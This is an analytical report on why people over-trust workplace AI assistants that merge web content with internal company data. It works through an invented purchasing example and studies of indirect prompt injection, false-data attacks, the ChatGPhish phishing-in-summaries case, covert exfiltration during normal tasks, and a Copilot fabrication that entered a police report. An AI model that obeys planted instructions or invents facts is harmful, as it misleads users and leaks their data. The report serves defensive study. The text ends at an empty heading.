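# Over-trust in AI assistants that combine web content with an organisation's own information

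## How web content and internal information end up in one answer

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer questions or do tasks for a user. Workplace assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and the business versions of ChatGPT draw on both internal information and outside content. Internal information is the organisation's own files, messages and records. Outside content is text that people outside the organisation can write or alter, including web pages, incoming mail and suppliers' documents, even when the mail and documents are stored on a company server. The assistant combines the two into one fluent answer. The worry is that people then over-trust the outside content, treating it as though a colleague had vetted it when usually nobody has.

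### A buyer asks about a renewal

In an invented example, a pump maker's purchasing department has 40 buyers and an assistant that can search the web and read mail and contracts. One buyer's contract with a supplier of seals runs out in ten weeks, and she asks the assistant, "Should we renew?"

The software around the model prepares the prompt before the model writes anything. According to Microsoft, Copilot takes the user's question, adds material from the mail, chats and documents which that user has permission to open, sends the enlarged prompt to the language model and passes the response back. In the invented department, the added material is the contract and a dozen mails, some from colleagues and some from the supplier's sales representative.

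Copilot searches the web at the same time, deriving a few words from the buyer's question and sending them to the Bing search engine. According to Microsoft, an internal document can shape those words too. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for a summary of an internal strategy paper on clean energy and asks whether another firm has announced something similar, and Copilot adds the paper's main theme to the query. Microsoft says that in Copilot Studio, which organisations use to build their own assistants, Bing returns page titles, snippets and citations, so a sentence in the answer may rest on a fragment of a page. The buyer may not know that a search took place. OpenAI has described ChatGPT as choosing automatically between a company's connected apps, a web search and what the model learned in training.

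All of this text now forms the context, meaning everything the model receives when it produces an answer, whatever its source. Suppose the buyer then reads:

*Renewal looks reasonable. The contract allows a one-year extension at the current price with 60 days' notice. Deliveries have been on time since June. The supplier holds a current quality certificate, and its main competitor has stopped making this type of seal.*

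In this invented answer, the terms of the extension come from the contract. The delivery record comes from an email from the supplier's representative, the certificate from the supplier's website, and the news about the competitor from a comment on a trade forum. Three of the four facts come from outside the organisation, and two of those come from the supplier, which wants the renewal.

Products used to keep the two more separate. An older version of Microsoft's documentation said users might receive two responses under separate headings, one from company resources and one from the web. The later version keeps the two headings for a question about a possible acquisition, but in the clean-energy example Copilot compares the internal paper directly with the web results. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* also says that a single on/off control for work data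 has replaced the separate Work and Web tabs. For licensed users it is on by default, and the web and any attachments are available alongside work data. Microsoft promises "a unified answer" for Copilot Studio.

OpenAI was stricter at first. When it launched its feature for searching company apps, ChatGPT could not search the web while the feature was on, according to *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*. But users could turn the feature off and continue the same conversation with its context intact, so company information and web content could already end up together. OpenAI planned to remove the restriction, and its *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* now describes a plugin that ChatGPT may use without an explicit request. Administrators can still turn off web search in Copilot. Where they leave it on, the general trend has been towards a single input box and a single answer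 that draws on both sources.

### Why the model has no dependable boundary

The model receives a contract and a forum comment as parts of one sequence, whereas a person who reads one and then the other knows which is which. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", which are the word fragments that a language model processes. He adds that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from.

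Older software solved a similar problem by letting a database accept a customer's entry in a form that it will never run as a command, whatever the customer types. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and does not inherently distinguish material to process from instructions to follow.

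This allows indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions placed in outside content as if the user had given them. In David C's example, a recruiter asks an assistant to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line of text in their CV that leads the assistant to recommend them for interview, and the recommendation looks ordinary to the recruiter.

Developers try to mark the difference by labelling each piece of text with its role, so that a web page is tagged as the output of a tool and the buyer's question as coming from the user. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how models represent these roles internally. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When text carried one label but was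 written in the style of another role, the classifiers mostly identified it as the role its style matched. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

An earlier experiment shows the same weakness without any attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) inserted harmless questions, such as what a group of crows is called, into text that the model was only supposed to process. They scored each model on the share of these questions it left unanswered, counting only those it answered when they appeared in its instructions, so a model that separated the two perfectly would score 100%. Nine models of that period scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, though hundreds of failures remained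 in a set of 9,160 cases. Retraining the open models raised their average score to 95.5%, but the share of questions they answered when these appeared in their instructions fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

Those models are now old, and the problem has become smaller but still exists. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents from several model families. In that test, 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to an automated judge, and 15.4% according to a stricter rule-based check. These figures are averages over deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often an ordinary buyer would encounter an attack.

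The lack of a boundary between data and instructions may not be permanent. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a model design that represents the two differently at the point where text enters the network, and David C says only that the problem "may never be totally mitigated". However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even a clean separation would leave a gap, because false data can mislead an agent that obeys no outside instructions. For a buyer, false data such as a wrong price may be the more ordinary danger.

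### What drops out on the way to the reader

If the buyer had done the search herself, she would have seen the forum's name above the comment about the competitor, perhaps with a date and username, and the sales representative's address at the top of the email. These cues show a statement's provenance, meaning where it came from and who could have written or changed it. The finished answer presents all four facts in the same tone and grammar, so the forum comment looks as reliable as the contract clause.

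Users can still find much of the information if they look for it. Copilot shows a Sources button below an answer that used the web, and Microsoft explains that users must select it to see the search query and the sites. The query stays in the chat for only 24 hours and does not appear at all in the Copilot pane inside Word or PowerPoint. OpenAI tells users to check source links "when an answer includes" them, implying that some answers do not.

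Separate headings would restore some of the missing information, but they sort text by where it is stored. Microsoft counts a user's mail as work data, and the representative's claim about punctual deliveries is in the buyer's mailbox. The claim could well appear under a heading such as "From your company's data", even though nobody at the company wrote it.

### Four kinds of bad content

The certificate in the invented answer could be wrong for quite different reasons, and in each case the buyer would see something different on opening the source.

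| Kind | What happened to the certificate | What the source would show |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | It lapsed last year and nobody updated the web page | The same claim, perhaps with an old date |
| Deliberate falsehood | The supplier never held it and claims it anyway | The same claim; only an independent register would settle the matter |
| Indirect prompt injection | Text in a supplier's document steers the model into vouching for it | Possibly nothing unusual, since the text may be invisible to a human reader |
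| The model's own invention | No document mentions it | No such claim, or no source at all |

Honest error is probably the least dramatic of these. Microsoft warns users that Copilot can give outdated answers from an old website or an earlier version of a file. Invention is a separate category because it is not web content, so a company that blocked every unreliable site would still have the problem. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, note that models present fabricated material in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, so the buyer cannot tell them apart by how they are worded.

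Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarises scans by researchers at Google and the security firm Forcepoint, who found planted instructions on ordinary web pages, hidden from human readers in various ways. Some were malicious, while others were pranks or harmless guidance.

Falsehood and injection are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a study from Amazon, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing them by the source's authority instead of the text's wording. They count planted text as an attack when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. In one of their cases, an agent must settle a refund from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the customer's evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99. The customer has no authority over the amount,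 so the false figure counts as injection even if it contains no command. Under the usual definition, which requires an instruction, it would only be a falsehood. If the task were only to report why the customer wants a refund, a false reason would be misinformation, because the customer is the proper source for it.

The usual definition is clearer for staff, but it can hide attacks that give false information rather than state the attacker's goal. In the Amazon study, 17.0% of attacks across five models succeeded without any defence. A defence that detects and removes suspicious text cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that stated the attacker's goal outright. With the same defence, attacks that misdescribed what a figure meant still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and those that misstated the current facts 12.1%.

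*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) found a similar gap in industrial paperwork tasks, including extracting data from vendors' quotations. The most robust of the five models tested never followed planted instructions to abandon its task, yet it replaced a true value with a false one in 45% of trials. These results call for caution because the documents were synthetic, half the trials put the planted text in the prompt rather than in a document, and the paper is inconsistent about which version of the model was used. Still, both studies suggest that a filter tuned to catch commands will let many false statements through.

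### Three routes to harm

Bad content in the context does nothing until it changes what somebody does or what the software does.

Bad content can work **through the user's judgement**. The buyer believes the certificate is current and renews, or she follows a link in the answer to a fraudulent site. All four kinds of bad content can work this way without any security system failing.

An attack can also work **through an approval**. An agent is an assistant that can act as well as answer, for instance by sending mail, running commands or buying things. If the invented department lets its assistant place orders, the product may show an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. The buyer then approves what looks like the order she asked for, but the bank account has been changed or the quantity inflated. Zhang and colleagues built their cases around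 this kind of tampering, in which the agent generally uses the tools the task requires and only a value is wrong. A defence that checked the agent's actions against a policy for the task barely reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, from 17.0% to 15.4%.

Finally, an attack can do harm **without involving the user**, who may have nothing to notice. Willison says this is possible when an assistant has access to private data, is exposed to content that an attacker can write, and has some means of sending information out. In the *INFUSE* tests, GPT-5 often carried out planted instructions alongside the requested work, and it completed the user's own task in 94.3% of attacked runs. A buyer could therefore get a good answer about the renewal while the assistant sent the contract prices elsewhere. Removing the assistant's ability to send email reduces this risk but may not eliminate it, because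 search queries also carry text out of the organisation, although Microsoft says that Copilot's queries omit whole documents and user identities.

If the buyer is attentive, she can question a claim in the assistant's answer and look it up. When the assistant asks her to approve an action, she can check only what the prompt shows, so she cannot catch a changed account number that is not on the screen. If data leaves without her seeing it, the protection has to come from limits on what the assistant can read and send.

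### Trust, reliance and checking too little

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish trust, a willingness to be vulnerable based on positive expectations of what another will do, from reliance, which is the action itself. People can rely on a system they don't trust because it saves time or reduces their workload. A buyer with nine renewals due on Friday may think little of the assistant and still paste its answer into the file. Her colleague may have every confidence in it and still look up each certificate because the department requires it. A survey that asked both whether they trust the assistant would wrongly suggest that the colleague is more likely to act on an incorrect answer.

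Over-reliance means acting on a system's wrong output when a reasonable check would have shown the error. Ibrahim and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include handing over tasks that people should have done themselves. The narrower definition is testable, and it does not blame people for errors they had no fair chance of finding. For example, a buyer fooled by a forged entry in an official register has not over-relied on the assistant.

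Two further terms describe how people come to over-rely on an assistant. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. It can go on for months without visible damage. A buyer who accepts thirty sound answers on large contracts without opening a source has been complacent, though she has not yet over-relied. Automation bias is letting a system's output replace one's own effort to find and weigh evidence. The buyer who used to ring the warehouse about late deliveries before every renewal, and who now reads the assistant's sentence about deliveries instead, shows automation bias even if she opens every link beneath it. Those links lead to the representative's mail, and the warehouse might have told her something different.

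## Do people trust web content more when an assistant delivers it?

The buyer in the invented example would probably hesitate if an anonymous member of a trade forum told her that a competitor had stopped making a type of seal. Several writers expect her to hesitate less when the same comment reaches her as a sentence in the assistant's answer. Extended to answers that mix web content with internal information, their argument has four premises:

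1. People are wary of unfamiliar websites and of messages they did not ask for.
2. An assistant removes the cues that prompt this wariness.
3. Someone who has handed over a task asks whether it is done, and stops asking whether the material is safe.
4. Correct facts from inside the organisation lend credit to the web claims beside them.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make most of this argument in *Are You Sure?*, which examines what they call agent-mediated deception. An attacker corrupts the data, tools or memory that an agent works with, and the agent then misleads its own user. In phishing, by contrast, the fraudulent message reaches the victim directly. People bring some scepticism to a message they did not ask for, but a user who gives an agent a task behaves like a manager and starts asking whether the work is done instead of whether it is safe. The false information also seems to come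 from the user's own side, so they don't treat it as warily as they would a message from an outsider.

Li and colleagues use older psychology to explain why people become less wary. They argue that handing over work saves effort, which encourages automation bias. Fluent, confident text makes its source seem credible, and a conversational style leads people to apply the social rules they use for trusting one another to software. They set out this explanation before their experiment with 303 participants and support it with earlier research on phishing, automation and persuasion.

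Most of the reasoning would hold even without an attacker. A buyer who only wants to know whether the renewal is finished will overlook an out-of-date certificate as easily as a forged one. The premise about correct internal facts is a separate addition, because Li and colleagues consider who delivers the web claim, not what appears beside it.

### How much people doubt a web page

The persistence of phishing shows that people are not reliably wary of strange messages. But the argument still holds if people are often careless, because it requires only that they doubt a claim more on the original page than in an assistant's answer.

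In *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, suggests that a few years ago a lay person with a computer problem might have felt some doubt while pasting in a solution found online. The same person, he suggests, is now likely to feel far more confident about a solution from a chatbot. He bases this on evidence that language models can change people's beliefs, but he calls it "a largely theoretical argument" and says he has yet to find a study of how language models affect the everyday security habits of people who don't program.

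In Kayser-Bril's example, the person pastes in the solution both times. Such doubt protects people only if it leads them to search again or call someone who knows. Kayser-Bril also raises the possibility that people who trust chatbots blindly would have done something foolish even without an assistant.

He asked computer repair shops how often customers had followed bad instructions from a chatbot. One shop in Bonn and one in Schweinfurt had seen no cases. Alexey Lavrov in Munich had seen several in which chatbots encouraged the owner of a damaged hard drive to keep testing and restarting it, which can make the damage worse. Three shops are too few to estimate a rate, and repairers never see the customers whose chatbot gave them a working fix. Lavrov's explanation differs from the one in the four premises. He thinks chatbots are too agreeable and go along with the customer's wish to solve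 the problem alone. Displaying the source of every sentence in the answer would not fix that.

### Web content in the assistant's own window

There is better evidence for the claim that an assistant removes cues, because anyone can inspect a product and see what it displays. The assistant's interface drops the forum's name or the sender's address, and sometimes adds a misleading cue.

The security company Permiso described such a case on 29 May 2026 under the name ChatGPhish. When a user asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page that an attacker has prepared, the reply contains the attacker's links, QR codes or fake security alerts, shown as live parts of ChatGPT's own response. According to Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026), this material takes on the look and authority of ChatGPT. Permiso calls the danger "trust transfer", a term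 it also applies to earlier research in which the raw text of an email gained credibility when it reappeared in polished AI output. It lists help articles, search results and internal portals among the pages that could carry such material.

Suppose the buyer asks for a summary of a supplier's delivery terms, and below it is a notice that her session has expired, with a link to sign in again. A request for her company password would look odd on a seal maker's website, but in the assistant's window it looks routine, and she may not connect it with the supplier.

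OpenAI marked Permiso's first submission "Not Reproducible", according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures*. Permiso submitted the problem again and later asked for clarification, but OpenAI had apparently not issued a fix by the time of disclosure. The finding therefore rests largely on the account of a company that sells security products. Even if that account is accurate, it covers only what ChatGPT would display, not how many users would click the link or whether fewer would have clicked it on the original page.

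eWeek advises readers to avoid asking ChatGPT to summarise web pages or, if they must, to choose sites they trust. That is reasonable advice for someone who picks the page, but the invented buyer asks about a renewal and her assistant picks the pages for her.

### A false page that assistants repeated

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested how easily a single page could get into such answers. On his little-visited website he published a ranking of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, supposedly based on a contest in South Dakota, and put himself first. He told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an episode of a *Scientific American* podcast, that both Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. He had also invented some traffic police famous for hula-hooping. When Pierre-Louis searched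 for them during the interview, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, described an officer in Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

This is bad web content, a deliberate falsehood that the assistants reported accurately. A reader who opened the source would have found the same claim on Germain's personal website, and he thinks she would have suspected him of bias for calling himself the world's best. He argues that an AI answer seems to come from the company behind the assistant, and experts he interviewed thought this made people more likely to be fooled.

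The argument depends on this comparison between a page and an assistant, but Germain's test had no readers in it. He does offer indirect evidence about behaviour, saying that the traffic Google sends to other sites has fallen by as much as 70% for certain kinds of search since it introduced AI Overviews. Many people evidently stop at the answer, but the drop in traffic doesn't show whether they stop because they believe it or because the question hardly mattered to them. It also doesn't show how critically they used to read the pages they opened.

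Some warning signs are still visible when an assistant repeats what a web page says. Google's early AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza to keep the cheese on, and recommended eating a small rock every day. Readers could spot these errors because the claims themselves were absurd. But the answer loses cues about the source, which people need most when a claim is plausible and they don't know enough to judge it themselves. For example, a statement that a supplier holds a quality certificate sounds equally plausible whether the certificate is valid or has lapsed.

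The buyer trusts the assistant too much only if her trust rises by more than the reliability of the material does. If the assistant chose better pages than she would, she would be right to believe its answer more readily than a page she had stumbled on. The planted page gives mixed evidence on this point. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* tried to displace Germain with an article about a contest of her own, and failed. Germain thinks the main reason was that several pages repeated his ranking by then, including his BBC article, even though that article said the claim was untrue. The assistant may have been responding to the number of mentions, which offers some protection against a single page but is a poor guide to truth.

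However, search specialists told Germain that the tricks that now work on AI tools would not have fooled search engines. He also cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some type and, in about 44% of cases, drew on a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. He advises people to rely on AI answers for common knowledge, where many sources agree, and to look for the original source whenever money or health is at stake. A buyer's questions tend to need that check, because money is at stake and few sources may cover the subject. For example, perhaps only three websites discuss who makes a particular seal, and the makers own two of them.

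### How a colleague's name replaced the source

The premise about delegation is easiest to examine in an organisation, where people build on each other's finished work. West Midlands Police provide a well-documented example. In October 2025 Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group for events at sports grounds recommended that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. The police had favoured this. In a written report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the force stated that Maccabi's last match in the UK was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match had taken place. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a House of Commons inquiry, attributes the reference to Microsoft Copilot.

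Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, described in a letter to the committee how the claim reached the report. The force's intelligence manager ran the Copilot search on 5 September and emailed the result that day to the silver commander, the officer in charge of the tactical plan. The commander noted it in his plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented it at a meeting of the operation's leadership, and it then went into the report, dated 23 October. The force's football officer had also searched Google, but Guildford does not say what he found.

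After the first email, the people who passed the information on did not need to trust Copilot, because they had heard about the match from a colleague whose job was to research such things. The members of the advisory group heard about it from the police. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for failing to challenge the police evidence, but accepted that the group would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation. The delegation premise fits this sequence well, but people trusted colleagues and official roles at least as much as the software.

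The claim's origin was lost as it was passed on. On 1 December the chief constable told the committee that the match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search was responsible. On 6 January 2026 he said that the force did not use AI and that the reference came from a Google search. He learned about Copilot three days later and corrected his evidence in writing. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. It had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not told him about it at first. In an invented equivalent, a buyer pastes the assistant's answer into the renewal file. Her manager sees her name on the note and assumes that she rang the warehouse.

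The case is weak evidence about web content, though. One interviewee told the chief inspector of constabulary that the match was "an AI hallucination", meaning that the model had invented it. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports this as the interviewee's description and does not establish what caused the error. The model most likely invented the match, but it could have produced the same sentence by muddling the details on a real page.

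The Home Affairs Committee also found that some of the force's claims about disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in November 2024 originated with Copilot. A police letter of 10 October, which drew partly on an AI search, said that "people were thrown into the river". Dutch police told Cooke that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. These claims are even harder to classify because the disorder really happened, so the false version could have begun on a web page, in the model or with an officer who exaggerated.

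Cooke attributed the force's errors to confirmation bias, concluding that its expectations about the visiting fans influenced the content and strength of its assessments. Some of the mistakes had no apparent connection with AI. The force's report said that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam, but the Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 when talking about a match in Paris. Some of the material never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no role in preparing the report. A force that garbled what foreign colleagues said in a video meeting might well have accepted a false fixture from an ordinary website too. Kayser-Bril's suspicion that some people would have gone wrong anyway also applies to this force.

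It would also be wrong to say that the fictitious match caused the ban, because the police did not mention it in the briefing of 16 October, when the group confirmed its advice to exclude the fans. The IOPC (2026), the police conduct watchdog, says the later report underpinned the decision. That is hard to reconcile with Cooke's chronology, although the group's chair did intend to use the report to reconsider the matter. In August 2026 the IOPC was still investigating an allegation that a staff member had taken inaccurate information from AI searches and had done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The force had suspended its officers' use of Copilot, and the suspension was still in place in March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026).

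### Whether a correct contract clause vouches for a forum comment

The premise about mixed answers has the least evidence, though it is easy to see how it would work. The buyer knows her contract, so she recognises the 60 days' notice in the assistant's answer and concludes that the assistant has done its job properly. That conclusion could then make her more likely to trust the sentence about the competitor.

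Her inference is partly sound. The correct clause is evidence that the assistant copies its sources accurately, and it did copy the forum comment accurately. But the clause is not evidence that the commenter knew the subject. Google and ChatGPT also copied Germain's ranking accurately. She would be mistaken to assume that a source is true because the assistant copied it accurately.

Internal facts could also make the buyer more sceptical of the rest of the answer. She is best able to judge these facts, so if the assistant gets the notice period wrong, she has an early reason to doubt everything else. Familiar material may also make her more critical than a page of unfamiliar claims would. The police report of 24 October mixed real intelligence with the invented match, and the advisory group received both without much challenge. But its members had so many reasons to defer to the police that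 nobody could tell how much the true statements influenced their response to the false one.

Surveys in which people say they distrust AI answers are relevant to this argument, and they may reveal people for whom the effect is reversed, who would doubt a regulator's correct notice because an assistant had passed it on. Other samples point in the opposite direction, such as Li and colleagues' participants, 97.0% of whom trusted AI agents. Neither result settles how people behave at work. A survey question about AI prompts people to think about safety, which Li and colleagues say they stop doing once they have delegated a task. Even people who distrust AI may still use its answer when they have nine renewals due.

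An experiment could test separately how the assistant and the correct internal facts affect trust. One group of buyers would read a false statement about a supplier's certificate on the supplier's own page. A second group would read the same statement in an assistant's answer drawn only from the web, and a third would read it in an answer that also quoted the organisation's contract with the supplier correctly. The researcher would record who accepted the statement and who checked the certifier's register. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the assistant, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the correct internal facts. Some of the certificates would have to be genuine, because otherwise a group that doubted everything would appear to have good judgement. The statement's wording would also have to be identical for all three groups, since a fluent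 rewrite might persuade people by itself.

Permiso's demonstration, Germain's planted page and the police inquiries all lack these comparison groups, so they can't establish whether blending affects trust or how much trust in an assistant differs from trust in a page. The invented department could run a small version of the experiment, but splitting 40 buyers three ways would leave 13 or 14 in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. It would learn more if every buyer judged several suppliers, rotating between the page, the web-only answer and the blended answer.

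## Why people check less as the tool proves reliable

After six months, a buyer has read about 3,000 of her assistant's answers and remembers hardly any that caused trouble. Suppose the 40 buyers in the invented department read 1,000 answers a day between them, and one answer in 1,000 contains a harmful web claim. Each buyer reads 25 answers a day, so she meets such a claim about once every 40 working days on average. Because the claims occur at random, she has a 37% chance of meeting none in any 40-day period.

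A harmful claim makes a buyer more careful only if she notices it. If she notices half of these claims, the assistant seems to fail about three times a year, compared with once in 440 working days if she notices one in eleven. The buyers who check least therefore see the fewest failures, and their experience gives them no reason to check more.

A run of correct answers is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. After 30 in a row, the error rate could still be nearly one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, a buyer would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row and would have to check every one.

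### Busy people and rare faults

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe a known pattern in which people with a heavy workload shift their attention to the tasks they do by hand and neglect the automated one, so they are slower to notice its errors. For example, a buyer with a supplier on the phone and two disputed invoices will deal with those first, because the assistant seems to be working well without her help. Romeo and Conti cite Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who traced complacency and automation bias to the same mechanisms of attention and decision-making.

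Competing tasks don't always have this effect. In an experiment by Sato and colleagues (2020), which Romeo and Conti include in their review, 40 people did a tracking task while monitoring an alert system that was only 70% reliable, and they monitored it effectively even under a high load. Conversely, an earlier review found over-reliance in people who had only one task, and linked it to how hard the automation was to verify. A buyer with time to spare may still skip the certifier's register if reaching the right entry takes six screens.

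Attention also tends to fall during a long, uneventful watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In a related problem, the prevalence effect, people are more likely to miss what they are searching for if it seldom appears.

When harmful answers are rare, most doubts are false alarms, which helps to explain why people check less. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a buyer doubts half of the harmful answers she reads and one in twenty of the sound ones. Out of 2,000 answers, she will doubt about 100 sound ones and, on average, one harmful one, so about 99 in 100 of her doubts will be false alarms. After a few months she may well conclude that following up a doubt wastes her time, and she will nearly always be right. A long series of approval prompts can dull attention in much the same way.

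### Losing the knowledge that a check needs

When the buyer used to ring the warehouse before each renewal to ask whether deliveries were on time, she also heard about damaged crates and a driver who never had the right papers. Once she relies on the assistant for delivery information, she stops hearing about such problems and has less to check its answers against.

Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates her point that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. It is a position paper that draws on evidence from several fields, and it describes the evidence on AI agents as still emerging. It adds that people who learn a job with AI may never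 acquire the judgement that their older colleagues are losing. Experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their own field. In the invented department, that might be a buyer who has bought seals for twenty years and now has to renew a software licence.

### Why a better tool can make checking less worthwhile

Checking less can be a sensible response to a good tool as well as a lapse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* shows this with a simple model of a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is suitable.

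The machine gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. A number *a* stands for the machine's precision: at *a* = 1 the score is pure noise, and as *a* grows the score approaches certainty. If a share *p* of all candidates is suitable, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is suitable is

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can follow the score or examine the application herself. In the model, examining it always gives the right answer but reduces her payoff by *C*, while a correct decision adds 1. She therefore examines the application when P lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, and otherwise follows the score. A more precise machine gives more candidates a P near 0 or 1, so she examines fewer applications and misses the machine's remaining errors in those she doesn't examine.

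The table shows this calculation for a case where half the candidates are suitable and an examination costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth.

| | Machine right 75% of the time on its own | Machine right 85% of the time on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Applications the recruiter examines | 80% | 49% |
| Wrong decisions by recruiter and machine together | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Recruiter's average cost per candidate, counting effort and errors | 0.090 | 0.065 |

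The recruiter and the better machine together make more mistakes, but she is still better off because the effort she saves outweighs the harm the extra mistakes do her. Her employer may see it differently if a bad hire harms the firm far more than it harms her. Accuracy recovers when the machine becomes nearly perfect, because it then makes few errors for her to catch.

Dell’Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters for an hour each to judge 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had measured each person's ability, so he knew the right answers. One group of recruiters had no AI, one had an AI with perfect predictions, and the two most important groups had AIs that were about 85% and 75% accurate. The recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was, and they could earn up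 to $20 extra for accurate judgements. The recruiters judged four applications unaided, then eight with their assigned AI, if any, and feedback on each decision. The main test was the final 32, which they judged without feedback.

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically than those with the 75% tool. They were also less accurate, and the more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

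The evidence that recruiters were less accurate with the stronger tool is weaker than the evidence that they made less effort. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's regression results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the stronger one. The two tools hardly differ on that measure. They differ more clearly when each decision is weighted by the recruiter's stated confidence, but even that difference is only just statistically significant. Collins also points out that the recruiters read different descriptions of the tools. The stronger tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker had performed "well" and made "some". This wording could have relaxed people as much as the accuracy did. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more hopeful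 about the results for time and effort.

For the invented department, the drop in effort is the more important finding. Even a tool that is wrong in 15% of cases made professionals look less closely, and the buyers' assistant gives buyers far less reason to look.

### Checks that could not have found the fault

Checking less is only part of the problem, because people can check and still miss the fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. One described examining a system's work at first, then leaving the work to it once it was clearly doing a good job. Another recalled starting to check again when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

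The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and in the remaining two it visibly failed those checks, with a comment pointing to the problem. The researchers warned the programmers in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

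The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). For 34 of the 43 they failed to fix (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did more than the compulsory check, but often their extra checks could not have revealed the fault. In one task, code that kept a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily show this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 cases, the programmers went no further than general checks like the first two. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they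 misread it.

A buyer makes the same kind of mistake if she checks the claim about the quality certificate against the supplier's out-of-date website. The effort of checking will make her more confident.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers fits Bainbridge's concern about lost skills, although it comes from comparing different people, not from following anyone's skills over time.

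Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to relax them. But the second group had only six people, and across the whole experiment programmers did about equally well before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The share of silent defects fixed also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions had performed, though their average confidence barely changed.

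These rates probably overstate how carefully a buyer would check. Two-thirds of the programmers' tasks began with faulty code, so the programmers had far more reason to look for errors than someone who meets one harmful claim in 1,000 answers. But one programmer admitted making less effort because the tasks seemed low-stakes, and a buyer committing the company's money might check more carefully.

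### Deferring to a tool with no track record

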